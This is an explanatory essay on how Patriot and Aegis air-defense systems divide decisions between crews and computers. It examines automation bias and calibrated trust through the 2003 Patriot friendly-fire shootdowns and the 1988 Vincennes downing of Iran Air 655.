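# What Patriot and Aegis Teach About Human Judgment in Autonomous Weapons and AI Decision Support

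## How do Patriot and Aegis divide the work between crew and computer?

Patriot and Aegis are American air-defense systems that combine radar, computers and guided missiles so that a small crew can find and shoot down incoming aircraft and missiles. Patriot travels on trucks and protects troops, bases and cities. The U.S. Army activated its first Patriot battalion in 1982, and 18 countries now operate the system, according to *Patriot*, an online profile from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Aegis operates mainly from warships. The U.S. Navy's first Aegis cruiser, USS Ticonderoga, dates from the early 1980s, and *Automation and Autonomy in Air Defence Systems Catalogue (v.1)* (Watts and Bode, 2021) lists Australia, Japan, South Korea and Spain among the other users. Both systems can fire without a person approving the particular shot. Both have also shot down aircraft that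 posed no threat, so they often come up in arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets on their own.

Militaries automated air defense early because attackers left them so little time to respond. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2021), a Washington research group, traces the push to the kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945 and then to the threat of atomic air attack on the United States. Patriot continued that push. *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987), a U.S. Army field manual for an early version, calls it the Army's first "fully automated, software-driven" air-defense weapon. That description slightly overstates the automation, since the crew still had plenty to do.

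The Army has changed Patriot's radar, missiles and software several times since 1987, and most details of the current software are not public. Public sources document the outline of an engagement well, but Watts and Bode warn that open material on automated functions is sometimes vague and even contradictory.

### One radar contact, from detection to launch

A Patriot battery has one radar, up to eight launchers, a power plant, antenna masts and a truck-mounted shelter called the engagement control station. Only the shelter is staffed during an air battle. A tactical control officer and an assistant sit at two display consoles, and a third soldier runs communications. The crew follows the battle through screens, data links and radio. According to CSIS, the officer approves targets and checks them against the rules of engagement (the standing orders on when a unit may fire), and the assistant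 sends the launch command. A battalion center coordinates up to six batteries, and above it an Air Force authority grants or withholds permission to engage.

John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory, has worked on Patriot and related systems for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes the decision cycle for a single contact as a series of questions: what is it, whose is it, is it a valid target, and should the battery fire?

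1. *Detection.* The antenna does not rotate; the computer steers the beam electronically across a sector of sky. When the radar detects an object, the computer opens a track, the running record of that object's position, speed, altitude and assigned identity. The crew's part is to point the radar toward the expected threat, switch on the transmitter and watch.

2. *Track classification.* The computer labels the track by type: an aircraft, a ballistic missile, or an anti-radiation missile, which homes on a radar's own emissions. A lot hangs on this label. A ballistic missile leaves hardly any time for discussion. An anti-radiation missile threatens the battery itself, so the crew may have standing permission to shoot it in self-defense. The crew can compare the label with outside information, if it has any and if there is time.

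3. *Identification.* The track now needs an owner. The U.S. Army manual lists the possible labels as friend, true friend, assumed friend, special friend, unknown and hostile. One piece of evidence is identification friend or foe (IFF), a radio exchange in which an aircraft answers a coded query to show that it is friendly. The others are the track's location, its speed and its electronic emissions. In manual identification mode an operator weighs these and assigns the label. In automatic identification mode the computer does it.

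4. *Authorization.* The computer arranges the targets in priority order. Then either an operator picks one and authorizes the engagement, or the computer picks one and fires. Which of these happens depends on the engagement mode.

5. *Launch and flight.* The control station sends the launcher guidance data and timing, and the launcher runs its countdown automatically. The radar picks up the missile after launch and guides it. The original missile relayed its own measurements of the target to the computer on the ground, which worked out the steering; the newer PAC-3 missile carries a radar seeker for the final approach. An operator can still abort the missile in flight. Afterwards the computer evaluates and records the result.

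Identification and engagement have separate settings. A crew can set engagement to semi-automatic, so that nothing launches without human action, while the computer handles identification. The operator then decides whether to fire at something the computer has already labeled hostile. Most of the evidence for that decision reaches the operator as labels the computer has assigned.

### Patriot's two engagement modes

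In semi-automatic mode, the system fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement. In automatic mode, the same crew sits at the same consoles, but the system fires unless an operator stops it. CSIS describes Patriot engagements as nearly autonomous, with only the final launch decision left to a person. That description fits semi-automatic mode but not automatic mode as Hawley explains it, in which a launch needs no human action.

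Hawley considers semi-automatic mode a modest step up from Hawk, the air-defense missile that came before Patriot. Automatic mode seemed to him so different from everything earlier that he asked one of the prime contractor's engineers where the logic had come from. The engineer said they had adapted it from Safeguard.

Safeguard, the first operational American anti-ballistic missile system, was deployed briefly in the 1970s to intercept the first missiles of a nuclear attack at the edge of space. Once someone gave the go-ahead, the computer controlled most of the battle. Hawley thinks that was reasonable because there is little innocent traffic at that altitude, and during a nuclear attack, hitting the wrong object would do much less harm than letting a warhead through. Patriot works lower down, in crowded airspace that friendly aircraft also use, so the chance of misclassifying or misidentifying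 a track is much higher.

The Safeguard story rests on Hawley's memory of one engineer's remark, and he cites no design document. The argument doesn't depend on the story, though, because it is about the mismatch between the logic and the airspace. Hawley also complains, more specifically, that automatic mode is mostly all-or-none. It has few "decision leverage points", his term for places where operators can influence the engagement logic while it runs, so they can stop an engagement but do little to steer it.

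He worked on studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984, and that work supported the view that automatic mode was unsuitable against ordinary aircraft. In its first guidance, the Army told units not to use the mode. It stayed in the system because it was available from Safeguard and might have been needed in some Cold War situations.

Upgrades from 1988 onward gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept short-range ballistic missiles, and in the 1991 Gulf War its crews fired at Iraqi Scuds in automatic mode. Hawley accepts that they had to, since such an engagement is too fast and too complicated for a person to work through by hand. *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024) reports that Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default. Hawley objects to using the mode without asking whether the situation suits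 it, though he would want it on against a large salvo of ballistic missiles.

### How an Aegis crew sets rules in advance

Before any contact appears, an Aegis crew can make many of its decisions by activating what the Navy calls doctrines, which are computer rules for treating tracks that fit a given description. Kahn and colleagues describe the choices, from most manual to most automatic.

| Setting | What the computer does | What remains for the crew |
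|---|---|---|
| Manual identification | Presents the track and its data | Weighs location, speed, IFF and emissions, and assigns an identity |
| IFF doctrine | Sends IFF queries automatically within a chosen area | Interprets the replies, unless another rule does |
| Identification doctrine | Labels tracks friend, unknown or hostile by location, speed, IFF and course | Checks the labels |
| Drop-Track doctrine | Removes tracks that match preset criteria for false ones, such as weather clutter | Works from the cleaned-up display |
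| Auto SM doctrine | Picks out threatening targets and alerts the crew | Engages them by hand |
| Auto-Special doctrine | Fires at threats that meet set parameters | Can halt the engagement |

The "SM" is the Standard Missile, which Aegis ships fire. The crew can activate the IFF, identification and Drop-Track doctrines separately or together. If a destroyer expected low, fast cruise missiles from one direction, its crew could let the computer fire on tracks that match that profile and keep every other engagement manual. This example is hypothetical, but defense against cruise missiles is the use for which Watts and Bode record an automatic Aegis mode.

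Much of the human judgment in such an arrangement happens early, when the crew chooses how the system will treat any track that meets certain numerical criteria. Well-chosen criteria save the ship seconds it badly needs, but if an airliner or a friendly jet meets them, the remaining safeguard is a person who notices in time.

Kahn and colleagues treat the two systems as functionally very similar, and their firing modes do match. Auto SM on Aegis corresponds to Patriot's semi-automatic mode, and Auto-Special to its automatic mode. But their comparison also shows that Aegis crews can automate querying, labeling and clutter removal separately, while Patriot has one automatic identification mode. Their sources for the Aegis settings are a 2003 Naval Postgraduate School thesis and a 1991 Navy training manual, so current ships may well offer other options.

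Several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify an air track on an Aegis ship, and they can do this by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode. The 1991 manual warns them that IFF equipment may be malfunctioning. If a contact doesn't reply, they should get as many air units to it as possible. If time is short and the correct reply still hasn't come, they too follow a fixed rule and must assume that the contact is an enemy.

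### Supervisory control, automation bias, brittleness and calibrated trust

Researchers who study people and automated machines have names for what can go right or wrong here.

In *supervisory control*, the machine runs the process while a person sets goals, monitors and intervenes. A Patriot crew works this way in automatic mode. Engineers call such a crew "on the loop" and a crew that makes all or most of the decisions itself "in the loop". After decades of watching crews, Hawley thinks people are very poor at supervisory control. The job requires them to stay alert through long stretches in which nothing happens and then grasp an unfamiliar situation almost at once. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, who commanded at the Army's air-defense center, described the problem as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic."

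*Automation bias* is the tendency to follow a machine's output instead of checking other evidence. Kahn and colleagues divide it into errors of omission, where a person fails to act because no alert came, and errors of commission, where a person follows a wrong instruction. In air defense, an operator would make an error of commission by authorizing a shot at a track wrongly marked hostile, despite hearing a radio report that doesn't fit. Semi-automatic mode does not eliminate automation bias. According to Kahn and colleagues, a person confirmed the engagement of a wrongly identified track in some of Patriot's 2003 friendly-fire incidents.

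*Brittleness* is a system's sharp loss of reliability in unusual or ambiguous situations. Rules written for clear cases help little in ambiguous ones, and Hawley thought Patriot's engagement rules were too brittle for the airspace where they were used. He mentions reports that Patriot units nearly fired on their own side in the 1991 war because the automatic mode made classification and identification errors. Those reports are anecdotal, and no such shootdown occurred in that war. Still, we would expect such close calls from a brittle system, and these reportedly happened twelve years before the fatal cases.

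*Calibrated trust* means relying on a system as much as its reliability in the situation at hand warrants. A Patriot crew with this kind of trust would let the computer engage a salvo of ballistic missiles on its own, but would double-check a lone "missile" where friendly aircraft are flying. Too little trust can also kill people, because operators who insist on checking every engagement may be overwhelmed in a mass missile attack. Hawley holds that crews can build calibrated trust only slowly, through experience of when the system deserves it and when it needs a closer look. Engineers wrote Patriot's rules, and a crew that practices long enough can in principle learn where those rules go wrong, though the Army may not have given its crews that much practice.

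### Why these two systems became evidence

Many other weapons have an automatic firing mode. Watts and Bode catalogue 28 air-defense systems, which at least sixty states have operated. For many of these systems, they could find no public figure even for response time.

Patriot and Aegis have left a much fuller record than most automated weapons. Patriot has fought in the Gulf War of 1991, in Iraq in 2003, in Yemen and in Ukraine. In Yemen alone, CSIS counts as many as 177 occasions on which the Saudi-led coalition engaged Houthi missiles. Aegis has been at sea for four decades. Officials have also investigated and written up accidents involving both systems. In 1988 the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner with nearly 300 people aboard, and the Department of Defense held a formal inquiry. In 2003 Patriot units destroyed a British Tornado and a U.S. Navy F-18,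 killing three airmen. An Army board, the British Ministry of Defence and a Pentagon advisory panel, the Defense Science Board, examined these cases of fratricide, the killing of one's own or allied forces by mistake. Investigators could ask what the computer displayed, what the crew believed and what its training had led it to expect, which nobody outside the military that owns the weapon can do for most automated weapons.

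## What went wrong in the 2003 Patriot shootdowns, and what did policy writers conclude?

When the United States and its allies invaded Iraq in March 2003, Patriot crews were there to stop short-range ballistic missiles, and they could also fire in self-defense at anti-radiation missiles. The Defense Science Board (2005), which published a short summary of its task force's classified report on Patriot's performance, notes that Patriot had no assigned role against aircraft in that war. In both shootdowns, the soldiers believed they were firing at a missile.

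### The Tornado

The fullest public account of the first shootdown is the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), which summarizes the findings of a Royal Air Force board of inquiry. Sources give different dates for the shootdown, which happened at 2:48 a.m. on 23 March in Kuwait, when it was still 22 March in Greenwich.

A Tornado with a pilot and a navigator was flying back to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq. Ground crew had found its identification friend or foe (IFF) system working before the engines started, but had tested only Mode 4, the encrypted mode. The aircrew later noted that the switches were set correctly. But the investigators found no firm evidence that the aircraft answered any IFF query during the mission. They thought the most likely explanation was a power failure that might not have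 shown up in the cockpit.

The Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles. Its communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so it could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighboring battery, and it had no data link to give it a wider picture of the airspace. As the Tornado began its descent, the computer labeled the track an anti-radiation missile, and the display showed it coming straight at the battery. The crew sent an IFF query and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. The missile hit the Tornado at 17,938 feet, killing both men instantly.

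The computer had applied its criteria as written. Those criteria were very broad because engineers had based them on the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and a jet descending toward a runway met them. The board thought the criteria should have been much tighter and based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. It also found that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

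The board named eight contributory factors. Five concern Patriot: the broad criteria, the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles, a firing doctrine and training that taught crews to engage early and trust the system, the missing links to headquarters, and the battery's IFF procedures. The other three are the fault in the Tornado's IFF, air routes that took no account of where the Patriot batteries were, and misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF. The board criticized the battery's IFF procedures because nobody had loaded the codes for Mode 1, an unencrypted signal that all coalition aircraft used. It's hard to say how much this mattered, because if the Tornado's whole IFF set had lost power, it presumably couldn't have answered in Mode 1 either.

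American officials put more of the blame on the aircraft. *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004) reports that U.S. Central Command, which ran the war, attributed the misidentification to the transponder failure and found no negligence by the Patriot crew. On the same day, the British defence minister Caplin (2004) told Parliament that "no single cause was to blame." The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance, a group that campaigns for missile defense, defends the crew more strongly, describing a descent much steeper than a normal landing and a track that would have hit the radar "within seconds." I would trust the British board over the Alliance because the board had the aircraft's data recorder. It found that the Tornado followed the published speed and height procedures and that the Patriot crew had about a minute to decide.

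### The F/A-18

After the first shootdown, commanders wanted an additional check before the batteries fired again. Hawley reports that they had batteries put their launchers on standby while leaving the system in automatic mode. The computer could still select a target, but no missile would launch until someone returned a launcher to ready.

On 2 April two Navy F/A-18s were near Karbala, in central Iraq, returning to the carrier USS Kitty Hawk. In Hawley's account, Patriot reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, a false track caused by electromagnetic interference in the radar. The tactical director at the battalion center ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries under him were in automatic mode for ballistic missiles, so the first available launcher fired. The PAC-3 interceptor's seeker had no missile to find, so it homed on one of the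 jets and killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White.

Hawley thinks the director either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. The standby arrangement made a routine readiness order the decision to fire, and the director apparently did not treat it as one.

Central Command's published summary, as described in the Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), gives a different account. One battery mistook the F/A-18 itself for an Iraqi missile and told the command center, which marked the jet's path as a missile track. Seconds later a second battery, closer to the front, made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was coming at it. Each report made the others more confident that they were seeing a missile. The center then ordered the launch of two missiles. The summary does not explain how anyone confused a jet with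 a much faster missile.

These accounts conflict on two points.

The accounts first differ on what the radar had picked up. Hawley describes a track with no object behind it, while Central Command describes a real aircraft that was mislabeled. Better classification rules might prevent mislabeling, but they would help less with interference that looks like a missile. On either account, the second battery's report was weaker evidence than it seemed, because two Patriot radars with similar software in similar conditions can easily make the same error.

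The accounts also differ on how the launch came about. The *Post* reports that the center ordered a launch. According to the summary, as quoted in a republished copy of NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the center ordered the battery "to launch status," two interceptors then went up, and soldiers violated the proper procedures for obtaining that status. If the copy is accurate, it fits Hawley's version well, and the *Post* probably compressed two steps into one. A third version comes from the Center for Naval Analyses, a research organization that works for the Navy. In Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, the journalist Kelsey Atherton quotes the center's 2019 finding that an operator approved the computer's recommendation "without independent scrutiny of the information available to him." That would be a clear case of automation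 bias. In Hawley's version, nobody knowingly approved anything. Hawley's version is better supported, but the public record does not settle the matter.

The sources also seem to disagree about blame. Hawley says an Army board recommended reprimanding the tactical director for failing to stop the missile in flight, a judgment he considers unfair hindsight. Central Command told the *Post* that no disciplinary action was warranted. Both accounts can be true if commanders did not follow the board's recommendation.

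After the second shootdown, the Air Force withdrew Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defense. According to Hawley, this more or less took Patriot out of the war, because crews often have no time to ask permission when a ballistic missile is incoming. Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles after the change.

### How many engagements were there?

Writers give several totals for Patriot's record in the war, mostly because they are counting different things.

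The Defense Science Board counts nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened defended areas. Patriot crews engaged all nine, and the board rates eight of those engagements as successes and the ninth as a probable success. The U.S. Army's *Army Announces Patriot Missile System's Performance In Operation Iraqi Freedom* (2004) claims nine out of nine. In *Patriot Hype, Patriot Reality* (2003), Victoria Samson of the Center for Defense Information, a Washington research group, called an earlier Army claim to a perfect record "at best, a wild twisting of the facts," because the Army's own report documented 23 Iraqi launches. Her complaint concerns missiles that Patriot never intercepted, so it does not change the number that crews fired at and hit. The NBC story's figure of 22 Patriot missiles fired counts interceptors, and a crew may fire two at one target, as happened with the F/A-18.

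Patriot units engaged 11 targets, of which nine were ballistic missiles and two (about 18 percent) were friendly aircraft. Hawley writes that two of 11 ballistic missile engagements were fratricides, which is slightly off because the computer had labeled the Tornado an anti-radiation missile.

That figure looks less bad for the software given how many friendly aircraft were in the air. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties (single flights by one aircraft) in the 30 days the board studied. The board put the ratio of friendly flights to enemy missiles at roughly 4,000 to 1.

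### Why a rare error can spoil the alarm

Suppose the computer wrongly labels a friendly aircraft as a missile once in every 10,000 sorties. This rate is invented, since nobody has published the real one. The 41,000 sorties would then produce about 4.1 false missile labels on average. If the computer also labeled all nine real missiles correctly, and there were no others, the crews would see about 13.1 missile labels, of which 4.1, or 31 percent, would be wrong.

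The computer in this example handles 99.99 percent of friendly sorties correctly, but a soldier looking at a missile symbol should still expect it to be wrong almost one time in three. Statisticians call it the base-rate fallacy when people judge an alarm by the detector's low error rate and forget how rare real threats are.

The result depends heavily on the number of real missiles. In the last column below, everything else is the same, but there are 900 incoming missiles, as in the kind of war Patriot's designers had feared.

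| False label on a friendly sortie | Expected false missiles | Share of missile labels that are wrong, with 9 real missiles | The same, with 900 real missiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 41 | 82% | 4.4% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 4.1 | 31% | 0.5% |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.4 | 4% | under 0.1% |

At any of these rates, a crew facing 900 missiles would be right to trust the label and fire. Trusting the same software in Iraq was much more dangerous. The Defense Science Board similarly found that Patriot's largely automatic operation, and the training that told operators to trust the software, suited heavy missile attacks but were a poor match for the war in Iraq. Philip Coyle, a former head of weapons testing at the Pentagon, had already made a similar argument in the Los Angeles Times' *Vaunted Patriot Missile Has a 'Friendly Fire' Failing*. He said the coalition controlled the skies, so nearly any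 aircraft there was American or British, and if crews couldn't tell a missile from an airplane, they needed much tighter rules of engagement.

A sortie may be the wrong unit for measuring the error rate, because many Patriot radars may see the same aircraft and each sighting is another chance for error. The board also uses this larger denominator. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, it estimates that there were millions of possible sightings of friendly aircraft. If every unit had seen every sortie, there would have been 2.46 million sightings and less than one shootdown per million, yet the two shootdowns killed three airmen.

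Neither the Army nor the Defense Science Board lists a real anti-radiation missile among Patriot's engagements. As far as the public record shows, crews in Iraq fired only once at a target labeled an anti-radiation missile, and it was the Tornado.

### Hawley's warning of 1992

Hawley was not surprised by any of this. In 1992 he was working on an automation project at Fort Bliss, Texas, then the home of the Army's air-defense school. The Army had come out of the Gulf War delighted with Patriot's automatic mode, but Hawley had been reading the research on how people work with automated machines and thought that continuing to rely on that mode would lead to trouble. He argued this with the people who developed the system and its training but, by his account, did not persuade them. He also made the argument in a paper, *The Human Side of Automation*, which applied the research to air defense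 and was not published until 2005.

After the shootdowns, he gave the old paper to the senior officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A few days later he saw a copy on the desk of a technical specialist on the investigation, who told him the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war.

Hawley is the only source for this story, and the public version appeared two years after the events. He says specialists in his field are very good at predicting the kinds of error that will occur but very weak at predicting when or how many, and he doesn't claim to have foreseen the shootdown of a Tornado over Kuwait. His claim about what specialists can predict is believable and useful to anyone deciding how to set up such a system, but it is hard to disprove, since a decade without such errors would also have been consistent with it.

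General Vane asked the Army Research Laboratory to investigate, and Hawley led much of the work. He concluded that the Army had trusted the system naively, had not prepared crews to oversee it, and had never addressed how much supervising an automated engagement differs from running one by hand. It had even reduced its crews' training and experience since the Gulf War. The Army's own board criticized training built on "rote drills," and Hawley thinks such drills leave a crew as brittle as the software. He also blames the way the Pentagon buys and tests software.

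From this he concludes that when a crew lacks the training to oversee its weapon, the weapon becomes "de facto" fully automatic, the point that later writers find most useful. Officials had long assured themselves that Patriot was under "positive human control," a requirement that he says nobody ever clearly defined. In practice, he thought, it could mean little more than having someone sit at the console. If that person accepts every recommendation the computer makes, the outcome is the same as if the computer had fired by itself.

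### What later writers made of the case

Paul Scharre helped establish the Pentagon's policies on autonomous systems before moving to CNAS. In his preface to Hawley's paper, he attributes the shootdowns to "a complex mix of human and machine failures" and presents Patriot as experience the military should study as it gives machines a larger role in combat. This fairly cautious conclusion is compatible with almost any policy except ignoring the problem.

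Atherton's essay for Brookings goes further, arguing that automation, and the speed that came with it, was "likely sufficient on its own" to cause the Tornado's loss, though the loss might not have happened had other systems worked. The British board does not rank its eight factors this way, and its findings count against the ranking. It concluded that a Mode 4 reply would have prevented both the label and the launch, and that a delay probably would have led to a new label. Automation may have been necessary for the accident, but it was not sufficient, because several other things also had to go wrong.

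Atherton then discusses how hard it is to find machine learning training data that represents a battlefield. Engineers had programmed Patriot's criteria, so its error did not come from training data. The problem was loosely similar, though, because the engineers had based the criteria on missiles from all over the world, while the crew needed criteria for Iraq.

The essay also describes a proposal from Larry Lewis, who wrote the 2019 naval analysis, for allowing more risk to machines so that they can wait for a better look instead of firing in self-defense. This makes sense for an unmanned drone, but a Patriot battery has soldiers in its control station, and waiting exposes them if the missile is real.

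According to an Army manual cited in the essay, crews must now engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually to reduce the risk of fratricide. They may still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. This rule would not have protected the Tornado or the F/A-18, because Patriot misidentified both as missiles and the rule only protects aircraft that the computer classifies as aircraft.

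Other retellings make more basic mistakes, largely because of the word "autonomous." The British board lists "autonomous Patriot battery operation" as a factor, meaning that the battery was working without direct links to its headquarters. FlightGlobal (2004) reported that the system was "operating in autonomous mode," which a reader could easily take to mean that the computer fired by itself. The British board describes a crew that had a minute to decide and launched the missile. SpaceNews reported that the Defense Science Board thought Patriot had "too much autonomy," which fairly summarizes one of that board's three findings. The other two, on IFF and on poor information sharing between units, would matter just as much to a crew that did everything by hand.

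Some accounts err the other way. Trench Art's *In 2003, a U.S. Air Force F-16 and a U.S. Army Missile* reports that the British ultimately blamed the Tornado's faulty IFF, which was only one of eight factors. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 445* describes Patriot as an AI system that the U.S. Navy deployed. The Army operated it, and calling a program of fixed criteria AI is a stretch as most readers now use the term.

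The 2003 shootdowns returned to the news in 2026, after Kuwaiti forces shot down American jets by mistake. New Lines' *A Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait Points to the Peril of AI* connected the incident to the dispute between the Pentagon and the AI company Anthropic over weapons that kill without human input. The flyingpenguin blog post *Hegseth Bans AI Safety, Three F-15E Shot Down by Friendly Fire* called it "a precise recurrence" of 2003. Confirming that would require knowing what label the Kuwaiti crew saw and how its weapon came to fire. The post also says that Patriot units caused three friendly-fire incidents in 2003, but in one of them an American F-16 fired on a Patriot battery.

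### Can two incidents carry these conclusions?

We can learn very little from two shootdowns about how often Patriot errs. If they were independent events with a constant chance per sortie, the usual 95 percent interval runs from about one in 170,000 sorties to one in 5,700, a thirtyfold range. We also can't tell how often operators corrected the machine by doubting a label and holding fire, because nobody holds an inquiry when an aircraft lands safely. The Defense Science Board says there is often too little data to determine the exact causes.

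There is much stronger evidence that Patriot could mistake friendly aircraft for targets. The Arms Control Association's *Patriot Scorecard Mixed; PAC-3 Use Limited* cites a U.S. Joint Forces Command spokesperson as saying that the system targeted friendly aircraft twice in a March 2000 exercise and that simulated engagements of friendly forces occurred again in April 2002. Exercises involve far fewer flights than a war, so errors in two of them suggest a rate well above one in 10,000, at least under the conditions the planners set. CBS-11 News (2004), whose reporter had traveled with a Patriot battery during the invasion, found evidence of friendly aircraft appearing on Patriot radars as incoming missiles. The board's task force wrote that Mode 4 IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and that it was puzzled why nobody had fixed the problem. Hawley says that errors like those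 of 2003 still occurred in tests of later software, mostly when events departed from the script.

It is harder to show that more human control would have saved the aircraft. The war's closest comparison is the F-16 incident of 24 March, when the pilot mistook a Patriot radar for an enemy missile site and fired on it, damaging the radar but hurting nobody. He made that mistake without a Patriot computer supplying the label. One case proves little, but people under threat also misidentify things, so more human control may replace an automated error with a human one.

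The two shootdowns also call for different remedies. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado needed a reason to doubt the label. They might have had one if they had known which missiles Iraq had, seen the return route on a data link, or practiced with false alarms, which the British board found missing from their training. A crew that doubted the label would have had a fair chance of deciding correctly, because they had a minute to spare and the label was likely to change. In the F/A-18 case, if Hawley's sequence of events is correct, commanders already doubted the labels and had added a human check. The check failed because the person in charge of it was not thinking about which mode the batteries were in. More suspicion of the label might have helped him, but he mainly needed to know what his order would do.

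Hawley's "de facto" claim fits the Tornado shootdown better than the F/A-18 shootdown. The Tornado crew fired where an automatic system with the same criteria would have fired, so their presence changed nothing. In the F/A-18 case, people had interrupted the automatic process and then restarted it by accident. The claim also risks becoming circular if the only sign that a crew was inadequately trained is that it failed to stop a bad shot. Hawley partly concedes this when he says he is no longer sure what "adequately trained" means for this kind of work. To test the claim properly, researchers would show crews with different amounts of training a mixture of correct and incorrect labels, and count how often each group overruled the incorrect ones without also rejecting the correct ones.

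## What does the shootdown of Iran Air 655 show about machine advice?

On 3 July 1988, fifteen years before the Patriot shootdowns, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS Vincennes made almost the reverse mistake. In Kuwait, Patriot's computer labeled a British jet a missile, and the crew believed the label. The computer on Vincennes tracked an Iranian airliner accurately, but sailors told their captain that it was a fighter descending toward the ship. He fired two missiles and killed all 290 people on the airliner.

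Rear Admiral William Fogarty's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988) reconstructed the engagement from the ship's data tapes. The tapes recorded the aircraft's path second by second and many of the buttons that operators pressed, but not what the captain and his closest advisers did at their own consoles. General George Crist, who headed U.S. Central Command, and Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, endorsed the report and added their own opinions. The three officers disagreed about whether better information would have prevented the shootdown.

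### A gunfight and an unidentified aircraft

Vincennes was in the Persian Gulf to protect shipping during the war between Iran and Iraq. In May 1987 Iraq had attacked another American warship, USS Stark, by mistake, and the American military then revised its rules so that captains did not have to wait for an enemy to fire first. In April 1988 American and Iranian forces fought in the Gulf, and Iranian F-4 fighters took off from Bandar Abbas, an airfield shared by civilian and military aircraft. Iran moved at least one F-14 there in late June, and American intelligence warned of an attack over the Fourth of July weekend. The crew of Vincennes had never been in combat.

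On the morning of 3 July the frigate USS Montgomery reported 13 Iranian gunboats near merchant ships in the Strait of Hormuz. Vincennes sent its helicopter to watch them, and at about 9:45 Iranian time one of the boats fired at the helicopter. Captain Will Rogers took the cruiser north at high speed. When he asked to open fire, headquarters told him to check that the boats were not leaving. He replied that they were approaching, got permission, and began shooting at 10:13. During the fight Vincennes entered Iranian territorial waters.

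Four minutes after the first shots, Iran Air 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai, 27 minutes late.

| Iranian time | Range (nautical miles) | Recorded altitude | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:17 | 47 | 900 feet | Aegis detects the aircraft, and an operator labels it "unknown, assumed enemy" |
| 10:20 | 34 | 6,160 feet | A sailor reports a military IFF reply, and another tags the track as an F-14 on a shared screen |
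| 10:21 | 29 | 7,000 feet | The ship tells headquarters that it will fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turns away; headquarters agrees but asks for warnings first |
| 10:22 | 20 | about 10,000 feet | Rogers holds fire |
| 10:23:45 | about 15 | about 11,400 feet | Reports of descent begin soon afterwards |
| 10:24:05 | about 11 | above 12,000 feet | Rogers turns the firing key |
| 10:24:43 | 8 | 13,500 feet | The first missile hits |

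Rogers was mostly watching the boats and relied on a senior officer beside him for information about aircraft. At 10:20 one of the ship's guns jammed, and Vincennes turned hard at 30 knots to aim the other. The turn threw books and loose equipment around the combat information center, the room from which the crew fought.

About seven minutes passed between detection and the turn of the firing key. Fogarty calculates that Rogers knew of a possible air threat for roughly three minutes and 40 seconds of that time. Crowe puts the time between the first report of descent and the decision to fire at 20 to 30 seconds, less than the Patriot crew had for the Tornado.

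### How the airliner became an F-14

The label "assumed enemy" did not reflect anyone's judgment of this aircraft. Standing orders gave it to every track that originated in Iran.

The F-14 label came from an IFF reply. The airliner was answering in Mode 3, which civilian and military aircraft both use, with the code 6760 that the control tower had assigned. But the sailor supervising identification saw a reply in Mode 2, a military mode, with the code 1100, which the ship's intelligence associated with Iranian F-14s. Airbus had never delivered an airliner equipped for Mode 2.

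Fogarty traces the error to the way the IFF display worked. An operator selected a track and placed a "gate" over it, and the display showed replies from inside the gate, but the gate did not move with the track. The supervisor selected the airliner as it took off and left it selected for almost 90 seconds, so the gate stayed over the airfield while the aircraft flew toward the ship. Weather that morning carried radio signals unusually far along the surface, so the Mode 2 reply could have come from a military aircraft parked at Bandar Abbas. Nobody has identified that aircraft. The ship's main system never associated a Mode 2 reply with the airliner, although at least three other operators also remembered seeing one.

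The supervisor had checked an airline schedule when the track first appeared, but the flight was running late. At 10:21 someone in the room noticed the track slowly climbing, jumped up and told Rogers that it might be a commercial aircraft. Rogers raised a hand to acknowledge him.

### Scenario fulfillment and the reports of descent

In the last minute, the tactical information coordinator, a petty officer, repeatedly announced that the aircraft was losing altitude and gaining speed, although his own console would have shown it climbing. By some accounts he was shouting.

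Fogarty asked a Navy psychiatrist and a physiologist to explain why the crew's testimony differed so much from the tapes. They suggested *scenario fulfillment*, in which a person who expects a particular event unconsciously fits new information to it and rejects or misperceives what does not fit. The crew expected an Iranian air attack, and a stray IFF reply seemed to confirm it. Once they thought the aircraft was an F-14, its silence looked like defiance and its position, three or four miles from the center of a 20-mile-wide air corridor, like a turn to attack.

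Much of that evidence did little to distinguish a fighter from an airliner. The Navy had told arriving ships that neither Iranian nor commercial aircraft would answer calls on the military distress frequency, yet Vincennes made five of its nine warnings there. It made the other four on the civilian distress frequency, addressing an "unknown" or "unidentified" aircraft by course and speed. Fogarty thinks the airliner's pilot was probably too busy after takeoff to listen. Since an airliner was also likely to stay silent, the aircraft's silence should have changed the crew's opinion very little.

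Scenario fulfillment explains this kind of over-reading well, but it explains less convincingly how someone could see a rising number and report a falling one. The two specialists arrived after the hearings had closed, and Crist says only that the concept could apply.

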